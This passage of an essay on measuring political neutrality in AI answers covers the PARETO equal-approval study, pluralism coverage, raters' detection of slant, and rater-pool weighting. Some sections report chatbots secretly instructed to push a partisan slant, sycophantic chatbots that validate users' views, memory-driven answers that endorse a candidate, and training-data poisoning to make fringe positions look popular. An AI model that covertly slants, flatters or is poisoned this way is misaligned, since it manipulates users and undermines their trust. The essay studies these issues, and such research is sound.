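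Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be nearly continuous, because tiny changes in wording can shift approval slightly. The other condition could fail if one side distrusted AI so much that it gave every answer a lower score than the other side did. In practice, a survey can test only a few answers, so there are always gaps, and the choice of *f* can then matter. Suppose only two of the tested answers are on the frontier. The first scores 0.50 with one side and 0.80 with the other, and the second scores 0.74 and 0.48. The second has the smaller difference (0.26 against 0.30), but the first scores slightly higher with its less satisfied side (0.50 against 0.48).

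### How the PARETO study worked

Stray and colleagues tested the definition with 7,434 Americans and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 policy issues that depend heavily on values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions rather than whether the climate is changing. For each issue, they searched past polls for a question that captured the main disagreement. On guns, they asked whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights", which resembles a question pollsters had asked in 39 surveys since 1993. A participant's answer determined their side on that issue, regardless of party.

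The researchers then collected ten prompts per issue, 200 in total, ranging from neutral questions to strongly charged ones on either side. They adapted nearly all of them from Reddit posts, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" The exception was a neutral question about school vouchers, which they wrote themselves because they couldn't find one. Each prompt received eight answers of roughly 150 words:

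- five default answers, from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick
- two one-sided answers from GPT-5.4, one for the policy and one against it
- one balanced answer, in which GPT-5.4 condensed the two one-sided answers into short paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a closing that took no side

Each side's case came first in half of the balanced answers. The researchers also removed bold type and headings so participants would judge the content rather than the formatting.

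Each participant read four answers on different issues without knowing which model had written them. They rated each answer on seven statements: the five described earlier, one about trusting the AI and one about using it again. This produced 208,152 ratings. The approval scores below come from the statement "I approve of this AI response", where "strongly disagree" counts as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means a little short of "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

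The definition applies to a single question, but only about 19 people rated each of the 1,600 answers, or nine or ten per side if the sides were equal. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of nine scores would have a standard error of 0.1, which is too imprecise to identify the most neutral answer. The researchers instead pooled the ten prompts on each issue and compared the eight kinds of answer. The results are therefore better evidence about kinds of answer than about individual answers.

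### Why equal scores are not enough

The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. "Conservative side" means the participants who took the more conservative position on an issue, and "liberal side" means those who took the more liberal one. The last two columns show the number of issues on which each kind of answer was on the frontier and the number on which it achieved maximum equal approval.

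| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
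| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

Suppose the averages for the balanced answer and the GPT and Grok defaults were scores for three answers to one question. The balanced answer and GPT's default would both be on the frontier, because the liberal side prefers GPT's default and the conservative side prefers the balanced answer. The balanced answer would be the more neutral of the two because the two sides' scores for it differ by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for GPT's default.

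Grok's scores also differ by only 0.01, so by equality alone it would be as neutral as the balanced answer. But both sides scored the balanced answer 0.08 higher. Grok's default is therefore off the frontier and does not meet the definition. Without the frontier requirement, a model could pass with answers that both sides disliked equally.

Grok's averages also hide large swings between issues. The liberal side liked its answers more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while the conservative side liked them more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Stray and colleagues report that the less satisfied side on each issue gave Grok an average of 0.56. The two sides' averages add up to 1.21, so the more satisfied side must have given it about 0.65. That makes the typical gap on a single issue about 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.09 for Gemini,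 0.08 for Claude and 0.03 for the balanced answers, so Grok was about as uneven as Gemini or Claude on a typical issue.

The choice of *f* hardly affected the results. The balanced answer came first on 12 issues under all three versions. When the researchers used the lower of the two scores, Claude gained one issue and Gemini lost one.

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. Stray was much less hopeful in 2025, suggesting that the best possible answer about whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. The survey didn't include Gaza, and its scores aren't percentages of people, but it shows that sides that disagree sharply about a policy can both like the same answer.

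Approval was lower when the prompt was politically charged. Participants were judging answers to other people's questions, and some may have reacted to a hostile question rather than the answer. The models may also have answered charged prompts less well. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints after a user reveals a belief.

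### What each side loses when an answer is balanced

Replacing a one-sided answer with a balanced one lowered average approval by 0.06 among raters on the side it had favoured and raised it by 0.21 among raters on the other side. These figures were the same whichever side the original answer favoured. The drop is about 8% of the original score, small enough that a company might keep most of its partisan users with a balanced model.

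The loss from balance depends on what people are asked, since ratings of fairness fell by at most 2%. Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represented their view among others, and explicitly not whether it was the text they wanted. "I approve of this AI response" can mean either, so the apparent loss might be smaller with his original question.

Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among people on the conservative side of abortion and by 14% among people on the liberal side of moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues think these people disapproved of including the other side at all, since the balanced answers gave both sides equal space. But the balanced answers also cut each side's case from a whole answer to a short paragraph, which may have left out arguments that some participants liked. Testing a one-sided answer of one short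 paragraph would distinguish between the two explanations. However, the cuts were similar on every issue, so they can't easily explain why approval fell so much more on abortion than on average.

Few participants strongly disliked the balanced answers. Their average rating across the seven statements was 0.25 or lower in 4% of cases, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided answers. Participants also commented in their own words, and an AI model sorted the comments. Among people who disliked a balanced answer, 10% complained of false balance, while 45%, or about 2% of everyone who read a balanced answer, complained that it was one-sided or unbalanced. This second complaint looks like the hostile media effect, because the answer's two paragraphs were the same length, though one side's arguments may have been weaker.

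#### The separate question about bias

The study's appendix compares results for the different statements. For "This AI response is biased against my view", the researchers reversed the scores so that a high score means little perceived bias. Balanced answers also averaged above 0.60 with both sides on this measure.

Stray and colleagues suggest that this statement correlated most weakly with the others because it is the only one a satisfied reader should disagree with, which makes it harder to process. It is also the only one about slant, so the weak correlation could mean that some people approved of answers they considered biased against them, or disapproved of answers they considered unbiased. A survey could test this by adding a negative statement about approval ("I dislike this response") and a positive one about slant ("This response treats my side as well as the other"). If the positive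 statement about slant also correlated weakly with approval, approval would be a poor measure of perceived slant.

### The case for equal approval and the objections to it

Drawing on research into mediation, Stray and colleagues argue that a mediator stays neutral so that both sides keep trusting the process, and that an AI should stay neutral for the same reason. They prefer sources that everyone trusts to separate sources for hostile camps. In their survey, approval was correlated with trust in the AI and with willingness to use it again. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which side they would be on would have reason to want both treated equally.

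#### Approval and truth

One objection to this definition is that people can approve of a false answer. Stray and colleagues reply that most political controversies involve values as well as facts, and that people disagree partly about which sources to believe. They also expect that if an answer misleads readers in favour of one side, the other side will notice and withdraw its approval, but they leave testing this to future research.

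The reply works best for errors that hurt one side and that people on that side can recognise. It doesn't help with a mistake that neither side notices, or with a fact that embarrasses both. Leaving out such a fact could raise approval on both sides, and the definition would then favour the less informative answer.

Stray thinks most users who ask an AI about the shape of the earth shouldn't have to read the case for a flat earth. But he thinks an answer to someone who believes the earth is flat should include the best arguments for that view alongside the stronger ones against it. His general rule is to represent positions that many people hold or that affect many people, so a false belief could be included if enough people held it.

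Experts could set the standard instead. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) turned advice from interviews with senior experts into flowcharts, with different rules for different kinds of prompt. Each answer either passes as approximately neutral or fails, and a second flowchart identifies whether a failed answer leans left or right. An expert may catch an error that both sides missed. But users who distrust the experts have no particular reason to trust the verdict, and trust was the purpose of neutrality in the argument for equal approval.

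#### Unequal power

Equal treatment of unequal groups can preserve the status quo. In a dispute between a powerful group and people it mistreats, a text that satisfies both equally may do little for the people who are mistreated. Stray and colleagues give three replies:

- Weaker groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one.
- Favouring the weaker side would drive away the stronger one, and the two would no longer share a source of information.
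- The sides often disagree about which of them has more power.

The reply about minorities depends on the issue. Wealthy people are a minority too, and equal weight helps them in a debate about taxing the wealthy. The other two replies are stronger, but they explain why a widely used AI might have to treat the sides equally without showing that equal treatment is just. Stray and colleagues accept that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some cases. A different *f* could allow for this, for example by making approval proportional to each side's size.

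#### Choosing the sides

This definition also requires someone to decide what the sides are. In PARETO, participants had to say whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. This puts a person who would ban every abortion on the same side as one who would allow several exceptions. If the first person hates a balanced answer and the second likes it, their side's average won't show the difference.

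The researchers suggest letting the public's opinions determine the sides, using a method called proportionally representative clustering. An organisation chooses a number of positions, *k*, to represent a population of *n* people. The method guarantees representation to any group of at least *n*/*k* people with sufficiently similar views. With 300 people and three positions, a group would need at least 100 members for this guarantee. Representation therefore depends on how many people hold a view, not on whether an expert finds it plausible.

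This definition doesn't remove the need for judgment, because someone still chooses the population, the measure of similarity and the number of groups, *k*. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. He also warns that an attacker could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe position look popular.

#### Raters who are hard to please

Some people will reject any answer that includes the other side. Stray thinks answers should include both sides out of respect for the people who hold the views, not out of a belief that the views are equally good. He and his colleagues add that factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to attack democracy itself. They allow exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence.

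That explains why an AI should include a view even if its opponents find it repugnant. But equal approval also gives each side a reason to be hard to please. Suppose both sides give an answer 0.70, and then one side becomes stricter and lowers its score to 0.60. To make the scores equal again, the developer has to change the answer in the stricter side's favour, although nothing was wrong with it before.

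A difference in hostile shift between the parties would have the same effect even if no one acted strategically. In the earlier example, Democrats shifted by 0.2 and Republicans by 0.8. If approval falls equally with each point of bias that raters see against themselves, the two parties will approve equally of an answer with a slant of +0.3, which favours Republicans. Democrats will see it as 0.5 points against them (0.3 + 0.2), and so will Republicans (0.8 − 0.3).

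PARETO suggests this is a small problem on average, since answers written to treat the sides evenly scored 0.68 and 0.69. The risk is greater on issues where one side is much harder to satisfy.

### Counting the views an answer represents

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, propose a rival test. Instead of comparing approval between two sides, they count how many of the public's viewpoints an answer represents. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. For each question:

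coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer / viewpoints in the window

A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

The study had 1,208 American participants and 60 questions, 15 of which came from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. They also voted on at least ten statements written by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as a viewpoint. An answer counted as representing a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

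One question had the same wording as PARETO's question about guns. PARETO divided people into two sides, but the votes in this study produced six groups. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, if each group counted equally, and 0.66 if groups were weighted by size. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, while the other seven models represented none of the six groups.

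The proportional clustering that Stray and colleagues suggest would not guarantee all six groups a place either. With *k* set to six, a group would need about 17% of the population to be guaranteed a place. The five smaller groups together made up 39%, so at most two of them could meet that threshold.

#### Why the two studies look so different

The models averaged only 0.35 to 0.41 for coverage, which seems much less encouraging than PARETO's finding that both sides could like the same answer. Even when Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as represented if any of the eight models represented it, coverage reached only 0.69.

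Part of the difference comes from the cut-off, which can make moderate satisfaction look like failure. A rating of 4 out of 5 equals 0.75 on PARETO's scale, so the balanced answers, with approval scores of 0.68 and 0.69, would fail if the same cut-off applied. The two studies also asked different questions about different models.

Splitting people into many groups also makes high coverage harder. About 60 people answered each question. On defunding the police, the algorithm sorted them into 17 groups of three or four people on average. Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked the groups and concluded that they reflected real differences in opinion, but an average rating from three people is still imprecise.

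Weighting groups by size reduces the influence of tiny groups and can change the results considerably. On the death penalty, o4-mini represented six of nine viewpoints, the most of any model. But only 46% of participants held one of those six, so most belonged to groups that didn't feel represented.

#### Representation without neutrality

Coverage measures something close to balance. Suppose answer B set out every view on the death penalty, then ended with the sentence about most democracies having given up executions. Every group might still feel represented, so the answer would get full marks for coverage even though it favoured abolition. Supporters of executions would probably approve of it less, however.

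Stray and colleagues object that adding viewpoints can only improve a coverage score, even though it makes an answer longer and may lower another group's approval. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can look more pluralistic by adding views that nobody holds. It recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. If people hold five views and an answer presents four of them plus two invented ones, its coverage is 4/5 and its validity is 4/6.

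Representing many views may also conflict with seeming neutral. Raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study saw o4-mini as the second most slanted model, yet it had the highest coverage on the questions the two studies shared. Across the seven models in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to be seen as slanting more towards Democrats (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and the slant score). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a bland centrist answer that leaves out minority views.

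The correlation depends almost entirely on o4-mini. Across the other six models, it is about +0.08, effectively zero. PARETO's results also suggest the opposite. Its participants rated the same answers for including their view and for being biased against it, and those who felt included tended to see less bias against themselves.

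## Whether raters miss slant that favours their own side

Equal approval works as a test of neutrality only if someone objects to a slanted answer. Stray and colleagues expect the side the answer hurts to object, and research on hostile media perceptions suggests that it will. But the side the answer helps may not object. For example, an opponent of the death penalty could read answer A, which argues only for abolition, and think it a fair summary.

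Slant that favours a rater's own side is called congenial slant. People often say that partisans are blind to it, which could mean any of three things:

- Blindness: the rater can't tell an answer with congenial slant from a balanced one.
- Leniency: the rater can tell them apart, but needs more evidence before calling an answer slanted if it favours their side.
- Understatement: the rater calls the answer slanted, but reports less slant than it has.

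If raters are lenient about slant that favours their own side, a company can compensate by changing the question. If they understate the slant, the company can correct their ratings, provided it knows how large the error is. But if they don't notice the slant, their ratings contain no information about it, and the company has to get that information from raters on the other side.

### Sensitivity and criterion

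Signal detection theory can separate a failure to see slant from leniency towards it. Psychologists borrowed the theory from research on radar, where an operator might miss aircraft because the screen is unclear or because they want to avoid false alarms. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells two things apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they say yes.

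Suppose researchers write some answers that are balanced and others that deliberately favour one side. They ask each rater, "Does this answer lean against your side?" A hit is a yes to an answer that does lean that way, and a false alarm is a yes to a balanced answer. They then do the same for congenial slant with the question "Does this answer lean towards your side?" For each question:

sensitivity *d′* = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

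criterion *c* = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the rater can't tell the answers apart. A positive *c* means the rater is reluctant to say yes, and a negative *c* means the rater says it readily.

| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
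|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant against the rater's side | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Congenial slant, lenient rater | 60% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.46 |
| Congenial slant, partly blind rater | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

In the top row, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(30%) is −0.524, so *d′* is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37.

The lenient rater and the partly blind rater both miss 40% of the answers that favour their side, twice the share of hostile answers that raters miss in the top row. A study that counted only misses could not tell them apart, but their judgments of balanced answers differ. The lenient rater seldom says that a balanced answer leans their way, so when they do report a favourable slant, that is good evidence of one. The partly blind rater says this of about 30% of balanced answers, and is only slightly more than half as sensitive to favourable slant as raters are to hostile slant.

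The hostile shift from the earlier model can make raters more lenient toward slant that favours their own side without making them less able to detect it. Suppose a rater's impressions of similar answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and every impression also shifts by 0.31 away from the rater's own side. Hostile answers then cross the rater's threshold more easily, and friendly ones less easily. The gap between the two criteria becomes 0.62, as in the table's top two rows, while sensitivity stays the same.

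A forced choice removes most of the criterion's influence. The rater sees a balanced answer beside a slanted one and must pick the one that leans further towards abolition. The standard formula predicts that the lenient rater would choose correctly 84% of the time and the partly blind rater 71% of the time.

Signal detection requires answers whose slant the researchers already know, which is hard to establish on contested questions. Writing slant in deliberately is easier to defend than deciding afterwards which ordinary answers are slanted. The method also reveals little about whether raters understate slant, since a yes-or-no question doesn't record how much they saw.

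### Finding biased words in friendly text

Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity directly in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, though with news rather than AI answers. They took 15 statements of 40 to 70 words from news articles, some leaning left, some right and some centrist. Three researchers with experience of the task marked the biased words. The three agreed only moderately at first, and settled 97 of the 216 words on the final list by discussion.

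The final sample was 214 Americans. In the first phase, they read nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Six groups each saw a different visual aid, such as highlighting on the biased words or a gauge showing low, medium or high bias, and a control group saw none. In the second phase, everyone read six statements about abortion without any aid and clicked on the words they thought were biased. After each statement in both phases, participants rated how much they agreed that it was biased.

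Participants found 32% of the words on the researchers' list of biased words, and 76% of the words they clicked were on it. Their average *d′*, a measure of how well they told biased words from other words, was 1.08, well above the zero expected from guessing. They were much better at avoiding false alarms than at finding the biased words.

Hinterreiter and colleagues report that people detected bias less accurately when a statement matched their politics. The size of this effect is easy to misread because the reference group is moderates, for whom a match is a centrist statement. The main coefficient for a match, +0.18, therefore describes moderates only. The coefficients for liberals (−0.29) and conservatives (−0.28) are differences from that figure, so the effect of a match on liberals is 0.18 − 0.29 = −0.11.

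The same addition gives the rest of this table. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a participant's clicks overlapped with the researchers' list. The average F1 was 0.47.

| Change when the statement matched the participant's politics | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to biased words (*d′*) | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Overlap with the researchers' list (F1) | −0.07 | +0.03 |
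| Overall rating of bias, in standard deviations | +0.15 | −0.06 |

Partisans lost only about a tenth of their sensitivity to bias when they read statements friendly to their own side. The paper doesn't give margins of error for these losses. If the estimates for moderates and partisans are roughly independent, the published standard errors imply margins of about ±0.17 for liberals' *d′* and ±0.20 for conservatives', so both losses could be due to chance. Liberals' drop in F1 is clearer, and their higher overall rating of bias slightly exceeds its margin of error.

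Liberals, then, seem to have found fewer of the biased words in liberal statements but still rated those statements as more biased, which is the opposite of leniency. Hinterreiter and colleagues suggest that familiar phrases read as natural to liberals even when they sense that the whole text is slanted. They also say that people across the political spectrum consistently rate content that favours their own side as less biased, but the ratings in their study don't support this.

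The choice of statements offers a simpler explanation. If the six test statements were divided evenly among three slants, only two leaned left. Those two may have used subtle wording in obviously partisan passages, so raters of any politics might miss the biased words and still sense the slant. The regression accounts for how much bias each statement contained but not for its direction, so it can't separate the difficulty of the liberal statements from liberals' reaction to them. The sample also leaned liberal, which makes the results for conservatives less certain.

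This is a reason to be careful about the form of the task when people rate AI answers. A company that asked liberal raters to highlight slanted phrases might conclude that they overlook left-wing slant, but if it asked the same people for an overall rating, it could conclude that they are unusually alert to it.

### Noticing that a chatbot is slanted

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice slant in conversation with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral. All three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with different hidden instructions. The slanted versions were told to respond as a "radical left" Democrat or "radical right" Republican without using words that would give this away. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current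 models write very differently, so the detection rates may not hold for them.

Each participant did two tasks and sent the chatbot at least three messages in each. In one task they learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which has stricter grounds for divorce. In the other they played a mayor dividing leftover money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Opinions tended to move toward the chatbot's slant, even when that slant opposed the participant's party. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut the schools' share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised it by 5.0.

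At the end, participants said whether they thought the chatbots were biased in any way. Among those who had used a slanted chatbot, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said yes. The counts in the paper's appendix imply that only 17 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot, or 15%, called it biased. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.12 and a *c* of about 0.47, which means that participants could tell slanted chatbots from neutral ones reasonably well but were reluctant to call any chatbot biased. With the same sensitivity but no leaning towards either answer (a *c* of zero), 71% would have called the slanted chatbots biased, and 29% would have wrongly said the same of the neutral one.

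The 54% figure combines people whose chatbot shared their politics with people whose chatbot opposed them, and Fisher and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, even in their appendix. If the groups were the same size, the figure could mean that 54% of each noticed the slant, or that 70% of the opposed group and 38% of the matched group did. Democrats and Republicans noticed it at equal rates, but both parties contained both groups, so this doesn't show whether the groups differed. The sample conversations in the appendix hint that they did, since people generally got on well with a chatbot that shared their politics, while some argued with one that didn't.

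An earlier experiment does separate people whose view the AI supported from those whose view it opposed. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About 1,000 of them had a writing assistant whose suggested continuations usually argued for one side. Afterwards they said whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those whose view it supported said no, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed.

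People noticed hostile slant three times as often as congenial slant, but most missed or excused even the hostile slant. Nobody used a neutral assistant, so there is no false alarm rate, and people may have either failed to see congenial slant or excused it. If sensitivity was the same in both groups, their criteria differed by 0.76, a bit more than in the worked example. The wording also makes it more plausible that they excused it, since people can find one-sided suggestions reasonable when they agree with them. People with a congenial assistant were more likely to say it had inspired or changed their argument (34% against about 20%), so many of them knew it was affecting what they wrote.

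This experiment used an even older model, and social media isn't a very partisan issue. Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants for their original views only at the end, to avoid committing them to a position before they wrote. Some people the assistant had persuaded may therefore have wrongly remembered agreeing with it all along.

#### Chatbots that agree with everyone

Some chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with whatever the user already thinks. On political questions, they give users on both sides answers slanted towards their own views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to the summary in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), people saw chatbots that validated their views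 as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as biased, although both were equally slanted in opposite directions.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people show "blindness to sycophantic AI". The comparison is evidence of a large difference in how people judge the two chatbots, but it can't establish that they fail to notice the sycophancy, because leniency would produce the same difference. Disagreement is also unpleasant in itself, so a user who has just argued with a chatbot for several minutes might call it biased partly because of how the conversation felt.

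People don't seem to consider sycophantic chatbots less objective outside politics either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 7% of people who got sycophantic advice about personal conflicts described the AI as objective, neutral or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% of those who got less flattering advice, a difference that wasn't significant. One might have expected more people to praise the more critical adviser for its objectivity, but this is weak evidence because few people raised the subject unprompted.

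#### Evidence against complete blindness

However, Democrats, on average, saw a left-wing slant in most companies' models, which they couldn't have done if they missed all slant that favoured their own side. In the experiment described earlier with one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot, most people recognised which way theirs leaned, including many who shared its politics. In the news experiment, partisans kept about nine tenths of their sensitivity when they read statements that favoured their side.

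These results are compatible with the 10% in the writing experiment if people notice strong slant towards their own side but overlook mild slant. The tasks also differed. Writers were busy with their own posts, while a paid rater reads an answer in order to judge it. Asking directly which party an answer favours may also reduce leniency, because a Democrat can say that an answer favours Democrats without criticising it. Questions about approval or fairness do not allow this, and PARETO's participants rated answers that argued only their own side as almost as fair as balanced ones.

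Understatement is harder to rule out. Republicans reported more left-wing slant than Democrats did, so Democrats understated it, Republicans overstated it, or both. Their ratings alone don't show which. Researchers could learn more by having people rate two mirror-image answers, such as one with three arguments for a tariff and one against, and another with one for and three against. If the tariff's supporters rate the slant of the first at 1 and the second at 2, while opponents do the reverse, both sides are reporting less slant when it favours them. Even then, they could be understating the slant that favours their side or overstating the slant against it.

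### The bias blind spot and whether warnings help

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the term "bias blind spot" in 2002 for people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Participants rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate even after reading how the tendency to do so could have affected their answers.

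*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* also uses the term "blind spot" for people's failure to see bias in an AI that agrees with them. In the 2002 sense, the blind spot instead concerns a rater's opinion of their own judgment, and a rater could have it while judging every text correctly. It makes rating errors hard to correct, because a rater who accepts that other people overlook slant that favours their own side may see no reason to check their own work.

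*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with slanted AI writing suggestions. Most didn't realise that the suggestions were biased, and their opinions moved towards the AI's position. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference to this shift.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party did reduce its influence. The share of people who abandoned a mistaken economic belief fell from 34% without a warning to 22% with the strongest one. The contrast suggests that people resist an AI when they learn that it leans towards the other side, but not when they hear only that it may be biased. The tasks also differed, because these participants argued with a chatbot that was openly trying to change their minds, rather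 than accepting suggestions as they typed. A warning about the opposing party does not help raters notice slant that favours their own side, because it gives them a reason to look harder for hostile slant.

Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who noticed the slant by themselves were influenced less, but their test could have missed such an effect. They predicted whether each person's opinion moved left or right, and added one term for whether the person had noticed the bias. If noticing made people resist, it would hold some back from moving left and others back from moving right, and the effects would largely cancel. A proper test would check, separately for each chatbot, whether noticing the bias weakened its influence. They also caution that they had few participants for this analysis, and that people who notice bias may differ from those who don't.

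Influence and detection are separate questions, and raters matter mainly for detection. None of these studies warned raters that they might overlook slant in their own favour and then measured whether they rated it better. Such a warning could easily seem to work without improving detection. Suppose it persuades the lenient rater in the worked example to drop their extra caution, so that *c* falls from 0.46 to 0 while *d′* stays at 1.43. Hits on congenial slant would rise from 60% to 76%, but false alarms would double from 12% to 24%. A company that tested the warning only on slanted answers would see only the rise in hits and wrongly conclude that its raters had become better at telling slanted answers from neutral ones.

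Specific instructions may reduce bias more than general ones. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with two sets of instructions. Telling people to be as objective as possible had little effect, but telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result largely removed the bias. A rater could similarly imagine the same answer with the sides swapped. An abolitionist reading answer A would imagine an equally confident paragraph in favour of executions and ask whether that would seem slanted. None of the studies above tested this with AI answers.

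Examples also seem to help. People who saw biased phrases highlighted in the first phase of the news experiment later had a *d′* 0.25 higher than the control group, on a new topic and without the highlighting. The gauge led people to find more of the biased words (38% against 25% in the control group) but didn't clearly raise *d′*, and Hinterreiter and colleagues think it mostly changed how many words people marked. They also say that visual aids didn't overcome partisan bias. But their analysis doesn't compare the effect of a political match with and without each aid, so highlighting may have helped more with politically matched statements than they suggest.

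### Slant that follows the user

In a mixed group of raters, slant that favours one side is likely to draw an objection from the other. A person using a chatbot alone has no such check. This matters more when answers vary by user, as in the Princeton audit from CITP Blog described earlier, where ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party.

In preliminary results, turning memory on or off changed an answer's slant, in either direction, by only 0.12 standard deviations more than ChatGPT's ordinary variation did. The changes were largest for questions about the news.

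Nobody could be expected to notice a change as small as the average in a single answer, but individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The AI judges rated the answer 0, or neutral, with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated it −3, the furthest possible towards the Democrats. Both open endorsements in the audit came from answers with memory on.

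An answer can move towards the user's party and become more neutral. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. By the judges' standard, personalisation had removed a slant towards the Democrats. Neither user would ordinarily see both versions, so the Democrat couldn't compare the endorsement with a neutral answer, and the Republican wouldn't know that the usual answer leaned towards the Democrats.

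If a company relied on users' own ratings of these answers, each answer would be rated only by people on the side it had moved towards. The Democrat in Michigan might well rate the endorsement as fair, and no Republican would rate that answer.

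## Who should be in the rater pool

A rater pool doesn't have to be entirely on one side to distort a score. Take a pool that is 80% Democratic and 20% Republican, and suppose that every rater has a hostile shift of 0.5, meaning that their ratings move half a point away from their own side. Democrats rate a fair answer at +0.5 and Republicans rate it at −0.5. The pool's average is:

0.8 × (+0.5) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = +0.3

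The fair answer seems to favour Republicans. If the developer revises it until the average score is zero, the new answer will have a slant of −0.3, which favours Democrats. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would only make the mistaken score more precise.

The error is the shift multiplied by the gap between the parties' shares of the pool (0.5 × 0.6). It is the same for every answer, so the pool's scores can be compared with each other but not with another pool's. If a company's pool of Democrats and Republicans goes from 50% to 60% Democratic between two releases, scores rise by 0.1 even if the model hasn't changed.

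If a pool has 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, a company can correct the imbalance by counting each Republican's rating four times. The weighted average is then only about as precise as one from 64 raters split evenly between the parties.

Giving Democrats and Republicans equal numbers or equal weights removes the error only if both sides shift equally. The table shows how three pools would score a fair answer in that case and when Democrats shift by 0.3 and Republicans by 0.7.

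| Pool | Both parties shift by 0.5 | Democrats shift by 0.3, Republicans by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% Democratic | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| 70% Democratic | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 50% Democratic | 0.00 | −0.20 |

With unequal shifts, the balanced pool is further from the truth than the 80% Democratic one, and the pool that gets the right score is 70% Democratic. But a company that doesn't know each party's shift couldn't know to recruit that pool. The best argument for equal weights is that the company doesn't have to decide which party exaggerates more.

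### What is known about raters' politics

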